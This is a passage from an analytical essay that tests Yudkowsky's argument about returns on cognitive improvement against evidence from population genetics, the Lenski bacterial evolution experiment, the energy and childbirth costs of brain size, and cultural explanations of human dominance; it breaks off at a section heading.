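The main weakness of the reply is that the size of the gap shows only the average return. Imagine that humans received 100 units of selection after the split from chimpanzees and ended up 100 points ahead. If returns were linear, the first 50 units and the last 50 each brought 50 points. If *a* was 0.5, the first 50 units brought 71 points and the last 50 only 29. Humans end up equally far ahead in both cases, and doubling the gap would not help to distinguish them. To do that, we would need to know how clever some intermediate species such as *Homo erectus* was, and how much of the selection had already happened by then.

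## How small the benefit of a useful mutation can become

Yudkowsky's fallback argument, which doesn't depend on knowing how selection pressure changed, is that each useful mutation still needed enough of an advantage to spread. If useful mutations had become much less useful as hominin minds improved, evolution would have slowed drastically, but brains kept growing. He therefore argues that the cognitive benefit of each mutation could not have fallen significantly, even if the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold.

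He relies on two standard formulas from population genetics. They set a minimum for the benefit of a useful mutation, but it is very low and applies to extra offspring rather than extra intelligence.

### The two formulas

Suppose the carriers of a new mutation have a fitness of 1 + *s* in a population of *N* individuals with an average fitness of 1. The mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation. If it does, fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

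The first formula accounts for chance in the early generations. Each copy of the mutation leaves 1 + *s* copies on average, but the number varies and is often zero. Let *p* be the probability that the descendants of a single copy never die out. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, then 1 − *p* = *e*^(−(1+*s*)*p*). When *s* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*. Even a mutation with a three percent advantage has only about a six percent chance of spreading.

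The second formula gives the time a successful mutation takes to spread through the population. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s*. The ratio starts near 1/*N*, when there is one carrier, and ends near *N*, when there is one non-carrier, so it has to grow by a factor of *N*². This takes ln(*N*²)/*s*, or 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, generations.

Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a three percent advantage in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so fixation takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages. The last column shows how many such mutations could reach fixation one after another in the 1.8 million years Yudkowsky allows between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*.

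| Advantage | Chance of fixation | Generations | Years | Fixations in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 82 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,620 | 66,000 | 27 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,200 | 656,000 | 2 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | 0 |

A mutation with a tenth of the advantage in Yudkowsky's example still has plenty of time to spread. Evolution could also produce far more than eight such improvements in the period, because unrelated mutations can spread at the same time. Even a mutation that depends on an earlier one can start spreading before the earlier one reaches fixation, since a mutation reaches half the population in about half the time that fixation takes.

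The lowest possible benefit is smaller still. In a finite population, the frequency of every variant drifts by chance, and selection has little influence on a variant's fate once *s* falls to about 1/(2*N*). Here *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually well below the number of individuals alive. For an effective size of 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, the threshold is 0.005 percent, a six-hundredth of the advantage in Yudkowsky's example.

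Near the threshold, the formula for fixation time no longer works. With an effective size of 10,000 and an advantage of 0.005 percent, it gives more than nine million years. But when a mutation with no effect reaches fixation, it takes about 4*N* generations on average, or one million years. Drift can carry a very slightly useful mutation through the population in a similar time.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a claim about speed. If useful mutations keep arising at the same rate but each brings a tenth of the benefit, fitness rises only a hundredth as fast, because each mutation has a tenth of the chance of spreading and adds a tenth as much when it does. A tenfold fall in benefits would therefore have slowed hominin evolution unless something else changed to make up for it.

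### Extra offspring and extra intelligence

The most obvious factor that could make a useful mutation's benefit, *s*, small is *k*, the fitness advantage that each unit of cognition brings. If a typical useful mutation improves cognition by *c*, then *s* = *kc*. Each such mutation has a chance of 2*kc* of spreading and adds *c* if it does, so if useful mutations arise at a constant rate, cognition improves at a pace proportional to *kc*².

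Now suppose that *k* rises a thousandfold, as in the scenario Yudkowsky takes seriously. The pace stays the same if *c* falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. *s* then rises by the same factor, perhaps from 0.1 percent to 3.2 percent. Each mutation improves its carriers much less relative to their parents' generation, but it spreads more easily, so the minimum advantage is not a constraint.

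Competition between hominins could have had this effect. Someone slightly better at finding food may eat only slightly more, but someone slightly better at outwitting a rival may win a mate or a place in the group that the rival would otherwise have had. Winning depends on being cleverer than the rival, so the benefit needn't shrink as everyone becomes cleverer. Small improvements in intelligence can therefore remain valuable long after they have stopped making much difference to hunting or toolmaking.

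Yudkowsky partly addresses this in his concession about runaway sexual selection, in which "everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even nominally smartest". But he thinks only a "baroque interpretation" of the brain-size record would show diminishing returns.

It is hard to say how much rivalry there was. The small share of competition in González-Forero's model is evidence against rivalry as the main cause of hominin brain growth, though the model doesn't include choosing mates for their intelligence. But even if rivalry explains only part of that growth, a mutation's fitness advantage would overstate its cognitive benefit as long as rivalry became more important over time.

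A mutation could also improve thinking a great deal and still bring only a small fitness advantage, because the advantage is what remains after subtracting the mutation's drawbacks, including the energy that extra brain tissue uses. So even if geneticists learned the fitness advantage of every mutation that spread among our ancestors, they would still need to know how *k* changed to work out the return on cognition.

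### Rarer mutations and smaller shifts

Returns can also diminish because useful mutations become rarer, even if each one is as useful as before. A population of 10,000 breeding adults carries 20,000 copies of the genome. If one in a million new copies has a useful mutation with a three percent advantage, such a mutation arises about every 50 generations. Only six percent of these mutations spread, so one spreads about every 833 generations, or 21,000 years.

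If useful mutations become ten times rarer, one succeeds only every 208,000 years, and improvement under the same selection pressure is ten times slower. Each mutation still has a three percent advantage, and both of Yudkowsky's formulas give the same results as before, so the minimum advantage does not rule out this slowdown. Fossils should show the slowdown, though, unless the population also grew tenfold and so produced ten times as many mutations.

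The formulas also follow one mutation at a time from its first appearance to fixation. But thousands of variants affect brain size and intelligence, and the average of either trait can change a great deal while hardly any of the variants reach fixation. Suppose brain size depends on 1,000 variants, each with a frequency of 50 percent, and each copy adds 3.9 cubic centimetres. This gives a heritability of about 0.5 if brains vary as much as they do today. Raising every variant's frequency to 51 percent gives the average person 20 more copies and a brain 78 cubic centimetres larger.

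At Gingerich's long-term rate of growth, this increase takes about 5,750 generations, or 144,000 years, and requires each variant to have an advantage of only 0.0007 percent. That is about a seventh of the level below which drift outweighs selection. Over the same period, drift would typically move any one variant's frequency by about 25 percentage points, while selection would add only one. But because drift raises some variants and lowers others, while selection pushes them all the same way, selection has the larger effect on their average frequency over a long enough time.

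A trait that depends on many genes still needs some minimum strength of selection to keep improving. Over millions of years, populations lose old variants and depend on new mutations to replace them, and most mutations that affect the brain probably make it work worse. If selection is too weak to keep these harmful mutations out, they can cancel the gains. We can't calculate this minimum from 2*s* and 2 ln(*N*)/*s*.

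### Bacteria under steady selection

In 1988, Richard Lenski began an experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that has let biologists see how returns change under steady selection. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) describe the routine in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. Every day, researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples, which it can revive later.

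Researchers can therefore make living bacteria compete with their ancestors, which is impossible with hominins. They mix the two in a flask, count each type before and after the competition, and define fitness as the ratio of their growth rates. Selection favors faster growth in much the same way throughout the experiment, so the number of generations is a fair measure of cumulative selection.

In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) followed the populations for 50,000 generations. Average fitness kept rising, but more and more slowly. The curve that fitted best was a power law, which has no upper limit:

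*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The table shows how long each equal step in fitness took, calculated from this curve.

| Fitness reached | Generation | Generations for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 340 | 340 |
| 1.2 | 1,130 | 790 |
| 1.3 | 2,880 | 1,750 |
| 1.4 | 6,510 | 3,630 |
| 1.5 | 13,700 | 7,150 |
| 1.6 | 27,100 | 13,500 |
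| 1.7 | 51,600 | 24,400 |

Each step takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and the seventh takes about 70 times as long as the first. This is much less than the tenfold increase per step that Yudkowsky argues against, but much more than a mild slowdown.

The power law also predicted new results well. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations and found that average fitness rose by another 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent, while a rival curve that levels off at a fitness of 1.70 had predicted 1.3 percent. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the original competitions, measuring fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. The power law still fitted better, although the fittest population often differed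 between the two measures. Fink and Manhart also constructed hypothetical cases in which fitness levels off by one measure and keeps rising by the other.

Continued evolution is weak evidence against diminishing returns. All nine populations of bacteria were still improving after 40,000 generations, even though a gain of the same size took far longer than it had at the start.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes early mutations with such large benefits that fitness rose in steps, followed by a long period of slower improvement. One possible reason for the slowdown is "diminishing-returns epistasis", in which the same mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Another is that useful mutations become rarer. The slowdown alone isn't enough to identify the cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that even models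 in which mutations don't interact directly can produce the same pattern.

Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) measured how common useful mutations were in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*. They inserted a piece of DNA at many thousands of places in the bacterial genome, usually disabling a gene, and tracked how each mutant fared in competition. In one population, 6.8 percent of the insertions helped the ancestor, 4.3 percent helped its descendants at generation 2,000, and 3.2 percent at generation 15,000. A second population gave similar results.

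Useful mutations became rarer, but probably not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Between generations 2,000 and 15,000, the share of useful insertions fell by about a quarter, while the slope of the power-law curve fell by more than four fifths. The rest of the slowdown presumably came from smaller benefits and from competition between useful mutations. Bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells can't combine, and one lineage usually drives out the other. Hominins largely avoid this problem because they reproduce sexually.

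The list of useful mutations also changed. Only 5.9 percent of those that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, and about 17 percent had become harmful. Most of the mutations that helped by then had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Each change closed off some further improvements and made others possible, so the bacteria were not simply using up a fixed stock. Something similar could happen in a brain, where better wiring might make a previously useless change worthwhile, but these results don't show whether the new opportunities would make up for the lost ones.

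In his doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida, a program in which pieces of computer code copy themselves, mutate and compete. It held in both the simplest and the most complex of the environments he used, and he suggests that it may be a general feature of evolving systems. If so, we might expect hominin fitness to have followed a similar curve under constant conditions, but we don't know how to convert gains in fitness into gains in cognition.

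Bacterial growth is a particularly poor stand-in for cognition. The bacteria do one job, turning a small daily supply of glucose into more bacteria, and some of their gains come from losing functions they no longer need. A lineage can't become generally more intelligent just by losing abilities. The researchers also deliberately kept the environment constant, while hominins changed theirs with tools and fire and had to compete with others whose minds were improving too.

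One of the twelve populations, however, evolved the ability to consume citrate, which the researchers had added to the liquid for a different purpose and which the ancestor couldn't use as food. The standard fitness test no longer works on this population. A cognitive advance that let hominins use a new food or a new kind of tool might similarly have given them new problems to solve. The smooth curve for bacteria living on glucose can't be used to predict how much improvement would follow.

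## Energy and childbirth as limits on brain size

A mutation that improves thinking can still fail to spread if the extra brain tissue needs too much food or makes birth too dangerous. Larger brains could therefore have evolved because they became more useful, because food and childbirth became less limiting, or both. The skulls look the same either way, but the difference matters for step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument, that hominins gained from better cognitive design and not merely from energy becoming easier to obtain.

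### What a brain costs

The adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. *Astrocytes Drive Divergent Metabolic Gene Expression in Humans and Chimpanzees* reports that other primates' brains use less than 10 percent. In children the share is much larger. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain burns at each age. At birth, the brain accounts for 52.5 percent of boys' resting energy use and 59.8 percent of girls'. The share peaks later in childhood, at about 66 percent.

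The brain uses little energy in absolute terms. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) cites measurements from two groups of hunter-gatherers, whose adults use about 1,230 to 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest. The brain's share, a fifth of that, is about 270 kilocalories a day, or 13 watts.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons and therefore, in primates, to its volume. The energy needs of the whole body rise more slowly, with roughly the three-quarters power of its mass. Doubling a primate's brain volume doubles the brain's energy use, while doubling its body mass raises the body's energy needs by only about 68 percent.

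This rule assumes that the mix of neurons stays similar, because some neurons use far more energy than others. *From fossils to mind* reports that the cerebral cortex has about 20 percent of the brain's neurons and uses nearly 60 percent of its energy, while the cerebellum has about 80 percent of the neurons and uses about 10 percent. The average neuron in the cortex therefore uses roughly 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum.

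Isler and van Schaik point out that the brain uses nearly the same amount of energy whatever the animal is doing, and that starving the brain can damage it permanently. An animal therefore can't save energy by thinking less for a while, and one with a large brain needs a steady supply of food all year. Among primates, species whose diets vary more with the seasons tend to have smaller brains for their body size.

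### Smaller guts or more food

In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, an influential explanation of how hominins got the energy for larger brains. The puzzle, according to *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition*, was that human brains had grown but resting energy use per kilogram of body did not seem to have risen to match. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that the energy came from the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is unusually small in humans. They argued that once hominins ate better food, they could digest it with a smaller gut, which left more energy for the brain. Among the 18 primate species in their data, those with larger brains had smaller guts.

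Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the hypothesis on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Isler and van Schaik say the results led them to reject it as a general rule for mammals or for primates, but they accept that it might still explain the human case. A comparison of 100 species can't exclude a trade-off that happened only once, in our lineage.

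An experiment with guppies shows that such a trade-off is at least possible. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) studied fish from lines bred for large or small brains. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, but they were no keener to eat and no better at digesting food. Isler and van Schaik add that large-brained females had fewer offspring.

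Direct measurements of energy use in apes and people later weakened the original puzzle. In *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016), Pontzer, Brown and colleagues measured total energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and so how much energy it has used.

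After allowing for body size and activity, Pontzer and colleagues found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference comes from higher energy use at rest. If a chimpanzee-sized brain used energy at the same rate per cubic centimetre as ours, it would need about 80 kilocalories a day instead of 270. Our extra brain tissue would then account for about 190 of the 400 kilocalories, leaving about 210 for other things, such as having children more often.

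It is less clear when hominins began to use more energy. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* examines bones for evidence. Relative to body mass, humans have a wider aorta, the main artery from the heart, than chimpanzees and gorillas. The aorta leaves an impression on the vertebrae of humans and Neanderthals but not on those of great apes. Neanderthals may therefore have had a similarly high energy budget, though such an impression is a very indirect measure of energy use.

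### Diet, cooking and shared childcare

A higher energy budget requires more food, or food that is easier to digest. Isler and van Schaik think that by about 1.8 million years ago our ancestors walked more efficiently, used weapons against predators, and hunted large animals together or drove other predators off their kills. That date falls within Gingerich's first growth phase, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago.

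Cooking makes many foods softer and easier to digest, so hominins who cooked would have got more energy from the same food. But the archaeological evidence for regular fire use comes from roughly the last 800,000 years. Cooking could have contributed to Gingerich's second growth phase, but it is a poor explanation for the first unless hominins were cooking long before they left clear traces of it.

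Raising children may have limited brain size more than feeding adults did. Isler and van Schaik find that larger-brained mammals reproduce more slowly, and that their longer lives don't fully make up for it. Above some brain size, which they call the "gray ceiling", a population reproduces too slowly to recover from a bad year or adapt to rapid change. They tentatively put this limit at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for apes. *Homo habilis* averaged 609, within that range, and *Homo ergaster* averaged 825, well above it.

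Humans have escaped this limit. Aiello's *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* gives an average of 2,013 days between births for chimpanzees and 1,114 for humans. Human mothers have children almost twice as often, even though each child must grow a brain three times as large. They can do this because other people help feed them and their children. In two South American hunter-gatherer societies, each couple with dependent children had help from an average of about 1.3 other adults.

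Help with childcare does not always lead to larger brains. Isler and van Schaik found that among nonhuman primates, species that share childcare have more offspring but smaller brains than species whose mothers raise their young alone. They suspect this is because helpers mostly carry infants rather than feed them, and because much of the brain's growth happens before birth, when helpers can do little.

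Isler and van Schaik tested how well several factors together predict relative brain size in nonhuman primates. Maximum lifespan and a diet that stays stable through the year explained 51.5 percent of the variation. Adding newborn size raised this to 79 percent, and adding shared childcare and group size raised it to 82.5 percent. They conclude that most primates would benefit from being smarter, and that brain size depends mainly on whether a species can sustain a larger brain.

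This may well be right, but the percentages don't establish it. Long life could result from large brains, as they acknowledge, and large newborns could result from selection for large brains rather than being something that made large brains possible.

### The obstetrical dilemma

A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Upright walking favours a narrow pelvis, but a large head needs a wide one, a conflict the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the "obstetrical dilemma". Washburn thought natural selection had resolved it by making birth happen earlier, while the head could still get through. This would explain why human newborns are so helpless. Their brains are less than 30 percent of adult size, compared with about 40 percent in chimpanzees.

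In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) argue that the mother's metabolism, not her pelvis, sets the time of birth. They point out that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate, given the mother's body size, and that a human newborn's brain is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's. The human newborn's brain looks underdeveloped only in comparison with the very large adult brain.

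Dunsworth and colleagues compare the energy a fetus needs with what its mother can supply. People can rarely sustain more than 2.0 to 2.5 times their resting energy use for long. Pregnant women reach about twice their resting rate by the sixth month and stay there, while the fetus's energy needs keep growing. By nine months, the fetus is about to push the mother's needs above 2.1 times her resting rate. Dunsworth and colleagues think the mother could not support even one more month of fetal growth.

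They also estimate that the pelvic opening would have to be about three centimetres wider to deliver a newborn with a brain at the chimpanzee stage of development, which is within the range of women today. They put such a brain at 640 cubic centimetres, compared with 350 to 400 in real newborns. The 640 figure implies an adult brain of 1,600. With the modern average of 1,330, the newborn's brain would be only 532, so the pelvis would need to widen even less.

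Researchers still dispute whether a wider pelvis makes walking harder. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, found that people with wider pelvises did not use more energy to walk or run. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* cites a reanalysis of their data in which energy use rose weakly with hip width in women. It adds that the participants were young recreational runners, so people whose hips made running difficult were unlikely to be included. There is also evidence against the metabolic explanation. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that a mother's metabolic rate does not predict newborn brain size or length of pregnancy in a large sample of species.

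Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that the pelvis limits brain size, but that this limit can change. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborns' heads with the entrance to the birth canal in 29 primate species. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but several other primates have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head is 1.92 times the size of the opening. They can still give birth, partly because babies come out face first and partly because the mother's hip bones temporarily separate, which doubles the size of the opening. But birth is dangerous for them, and in one captive colony 16 percent of infants were stillborn.

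Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, reconstructed two unusually complete Neanderthal pelvises. The parts that matter for birth were very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differed. They conclude that the main conflict is probably between birth and the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the abdominal organs. These muscles are less stable across a larger opening. The evidence for Neanderthal women comes from only two adult pelvises, and both needed reconstruction.

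None of these explanations implies a maximum size for the *adult* brain, because more than 70 percent of its growth happens after birth. A lineage could evolve larger adult brains through longer growth, but this would require more food in childhood, when the brain already uses about two thirds of the body's resting energy. Birth may limit how much the brain can grow inside the mother, but energy affects its growth both before and after birth.

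Yudkowsky thinks difficult births are enough to explain why nobody is born with a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would make a person superintelligent. He doubts that ordinary heads are at the limit, since some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. Neanderthals' large brains are also evidence against a strict limit.

### The Jevons argument

Yudkowsky uses the brain's energy use as evidence about its design. He assumes that in a species close to evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy adds about the same number of offspring wherever the body uses it. If it added more in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favor individuals whose bodies moved energy from the brain to the immune system, until the two benefits were about equal.

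He then imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If hominins had nothing more to gain from thinking better, their brains should then have shrunk, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. But someone who had kept their rooms dim to save money might add so many lamps that the electricity bill goes up, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

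Because hominin brains grew, Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He admits that this gives almost no information about *how much* a larger brain would help with the same algorithms.

### A model of the best brain size

A simple model shows when this inference works. Let *B* be brain size and *e* the brain's efficiency, so that *eB* is the amount of mental work it does. Let *c* be the cost of each unit of brain, measured in lost offspring. This cost depends both on how much energy the tissue uses and on how hard it is to get that energy. The net benefit is

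(*eB*)^α − *cB*

where α is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of brain adds less than the one before. The best size is the one at which a little more brain would add exactly as much benefit as cost:

*B* = (α*e*^α/*c*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, this simplifies to *B* = *e*/(4*c*²). A brain four times as efficient should then be four times as large, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But halving the burden *c* would also make the brain four times as large, with no improvement in design.

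| Change | Best brain size | Mental work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency rises fourfold | 4 | 16 |
| Cost falls by half | 4 | 4 |

The two skulls would be identical, although one brain would do four times as much mental work as the other. We could tell the brains apart only by measuring what they could do.

Brains grow in both cases even though returns on size diminish. With α at 0.5, doubling the brain increases its benefit by only 41 percent. The growth of hominin brains therefore isn't evidence that returns on size were linear or increasing.

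If the benefit is logarithmic, ln(*eB*) replaces (*eB*)^α, and the best size is 1/*c*. Efficiency (*e*) has no effect on the best size, because a better design adds the same benefit to a brain of any size. The next table shows how much *e* or *c* alone would have to change to quadruple the best size.

| Benefit of mental work | Change in efficiency | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | rises 1.4-fold | falls to three quarters |
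| α = 0.5 | rises fourfold | falls to half |
| α = 0.2 | rises 256-fold | falls to a third |
| Logarithmic | no increase is enough | falls to a quarter |

Yudkowsky's inference is valid if the energy and childbirth burden of extra brain tissue stayed the same during human evolution. Brain growth would then rule out a logarithmic benefit, in which each doubling of brain size adds the same amount, and any benefit that levels off more sharply. But if the burden fell to a quarter of its earlier level, brains would have grown fourfold even with a logarithmic benefit. Such a benefit is much like the exponential hardware requirement that Yudkowsky wants to rule out.

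### Cheaper brains and hidden improvements

The number of offspring lost for each unit of brain probably did fall. Each cubic centimetre of brain may use as much energy as it ever did, but humans obtain more energy than other apes and have children more often. If α is 0.5, halving this loss is enough to explain a fourfold increase in brain size. Better food and help with children could plausibly have halved it, though nobody has measured it.

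This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that the change from *Australopithecus* to us would have been much faster if it had only required a larger brain. The argument depends on the assumption that hominins could have fed a larger brain from the start. If they couldn't, brain size would have increased only as diet and childcare slowly changed, however easy it was to grow more brain tissue.

He could reply that hominins obtained better food because they were cleverer, since hunting, toolmaking and control of fire all take skill. If better algorithms led to better hunting, which made brains easier to feed, then better design was partly responsible for easing the energy limit. Isler and van Schaik describe such a feedback loop and say it makes cause and effect impossible to separate. They suggest that shared childcare could have started the loop without greater intelligence, since some small-brained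 primates also practise it.

The limits could also have had the opposite effect and hidden improvements in design. If birth or a shortage of food had kept brains at a fixed size, efficiency and mental work could both have risen fourfold while the fossils showed no growth. Gingerich's second pause could have been such a period. Brain growth would then underestimate the gains from better design.

Better algorithms can also be less valuable in a small brain. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves all of a company's processes by one percent, which is worth buying for a company worth a billion dollars but not for one worth ten million. An improvement in wiring likewise helps more in a larger brain. So when food became easier to get, selection for better algorithms may have become stronger too.

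The evidence that large brains became easier to support is better than the evidence for hidden improvements in the brain's algorithms. Humans' larger energy budget and shorter gaps between births can be measured in living people, and the limits on brain size look fairly flexible. Squirrel monkeys give birth even though the newborn's head fits the birth canal much more tightly than in humans, and three separate lineages of *Homo* evolved larger brains. Better algorithms may still have been essential, but brain growth alone is weak evidence for them.

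### What limits computers instead

Neither the width of a birth canal nor the energy a mother can supply limits the size of a computer. Its owners can also switch it off for a month without damaging it. The gray ceiling doesn't apply to software either, because copying even a very large program takes far less time than raising a child.

AI systems still need energy, along with chips, cooling and buildings, but these cost money, whereas a larger brain could leave a hominin with fewer offspring. Computing power can also increase much faster than brain size. Hominin brains took millions of years to grow about fourfold, while Yudkowsky imagines an incautious group running a promising AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power as before.

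He thinks more hardware alone might push an AI past the point where its improvements sustain themselves, much as adding uranium bricks made the chain reaction in Fermi's pile self-sustaining. Hardware and algorithms would each make the other more valuable, as they may have done in hominins. But he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

The model of brain size also applies to someone buying computers, with *B* as computing power, *e* as software efficiency and *c* as the price per unit of computing. Better software may lead the buyer to get more computers, fewer, or the same number, depending on how quickly the benefits diminish. Computing power could also grow because chips got cheaper, with no improvement in software. Engineers can separate these causes by running an old program and a new one on the same machine. The equivalent test for hominins would require running the algorithms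 of *Australopithecus* in a brain the size of ours, which nobody can do.

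## Do culture and language explain human dominance?

Step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument is that hominins gained from better cognitive design. Easier access to energy is one alternative explanation, and culture is another. Humans may outdo chimpanzees mainly because human knowledge builds up across many people and generations. Nobody could make a smartphone, or even a good steel knife, starting from nothing. If cumulative culture explains most of what people achieve, the Moon landing is poor evidence about individual brains.

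The timing of human achievements supports this objection. Brains have not grown since the late Ice Age and may have shrunk, yet farming, cities, writing and science all came later. *How minimal is our intelligence?* argues that there is no evidence that cleverer brains had to evolve before pottery or farming could begin, and that a known genetic change unrelated to the brain is enough to explain why civilization did not begin 130,000 years ago. Whatever caused the delay, people with roughly the same brains have been both hunter-gatherers and rocket engineers. Much of the visible gap between us and chimpanzees therefore appeared without any known improvement in the brain.

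### Hanson's and Henrich's versions

Hanson came to the objection through economic growth. In the 2008 posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he lists the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three strong transitions, which he thinks changed growth rates by similar amounts. He attributes farming to accumulated know-how, since people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guesses that industry began when the economy became large and dense enough for networks of specialists. Neither explanation involves a better brain. The first transition matters most here, but he wrote that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on it.

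In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias after a live debate, Robin Hanson credits human success to the accumulation of insights through culture. He argues that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more uses for it. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has "enough" support. A small difference between two species could then produce an enormous difference in their achievements. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements, not from a clear difference in brain architecture.

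Hanson also argues that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made the population they could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later. He infers that any improvement in the brain must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. But brains that were better at inventing things could also have led to faster growth without an initial jump, so population growth alone can't show whether humans became better at inventing or at learning from others.

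The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further, arguing in *The Secret of Our Success* that without a stock of cultural knowledge, individual humans are not much more intelligent than other apes. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who got lost in places where local people lived well. In 1854, Isaac Strain led an American expedition into the Darién jungle of Panama. Henrich points out that Strain's men had ample supplies, were highly motivated and cooperated well, but could not master the basics of foraging there. He thinks they would have lost a survival contest to small-brained monkeys from some other forest.

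These cases show that a large brain is not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place, but they are a less fair test of how much brains matter. The monkeys would have had bodies built for climbing and guts suited to raw plants, while people have small guts and depend on prepared food. The explorers also had nobody to teach them, and learning from a teacher may be what human brains do best.

Henrich (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, observes that most researchers who study human intelligence grew up in Western, industrialized societies, which focus more on individual accomplishments than some other societies do. This background could lead researchers to overestimate how much individual brains contribute, but it doesn't show how much they actually contribute.

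Stout and Hecht (2017) find it puzzling that so few species have cumulative culture if it is so useful, and warn that comparing species is a poor way to explain a unique event. Their own account starts from the skilled hands and hand-eye coordination that humans share with other primates. Henrich describes a "startup" problem: a larger brain is a net benefit only if there is plenty of useful knowledge to learn, but a species needs large brains to build up that knowledge. He suggests that living on the ground helped our ancestors overcome this problem. Their hands were free, they could find tools that others had dropped, and predators forced them into larger groups, where they had more individuals to copy. He admits that this account is speculative.

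### Toddlers against apes

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared individuals directly by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and following another individual's gaze or intentions.

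Children and chimpanzees got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got about 59 percent. On the social trials, the children got about 74 percent right, while the two ape species got 33 to 36 percent. The children's brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but this gave them no overall advantage on the physical tasks.

The result fits the view that humans are specialized for culture, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Many of the apes were much closer to maturity than the children. Human adults would do far better on the physical tasks, but they have also had years of teaching, so testing them would bring culture back into the comparison. The primatologist Christophe Boesch also objected that the children in such studies deal with an experimenter of their own species, while the apes have to interpret the gestures of another species, which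 could lower the apes' social scores.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that brains are unimportant, because learning from a demonstration depends on the individual's brain. If human toddlers are much better at it than adult apes, evolution improved that part of cognition, even if it did little to improve toddlers' understanding of tools.

### How far apes can build on each other's knowledge

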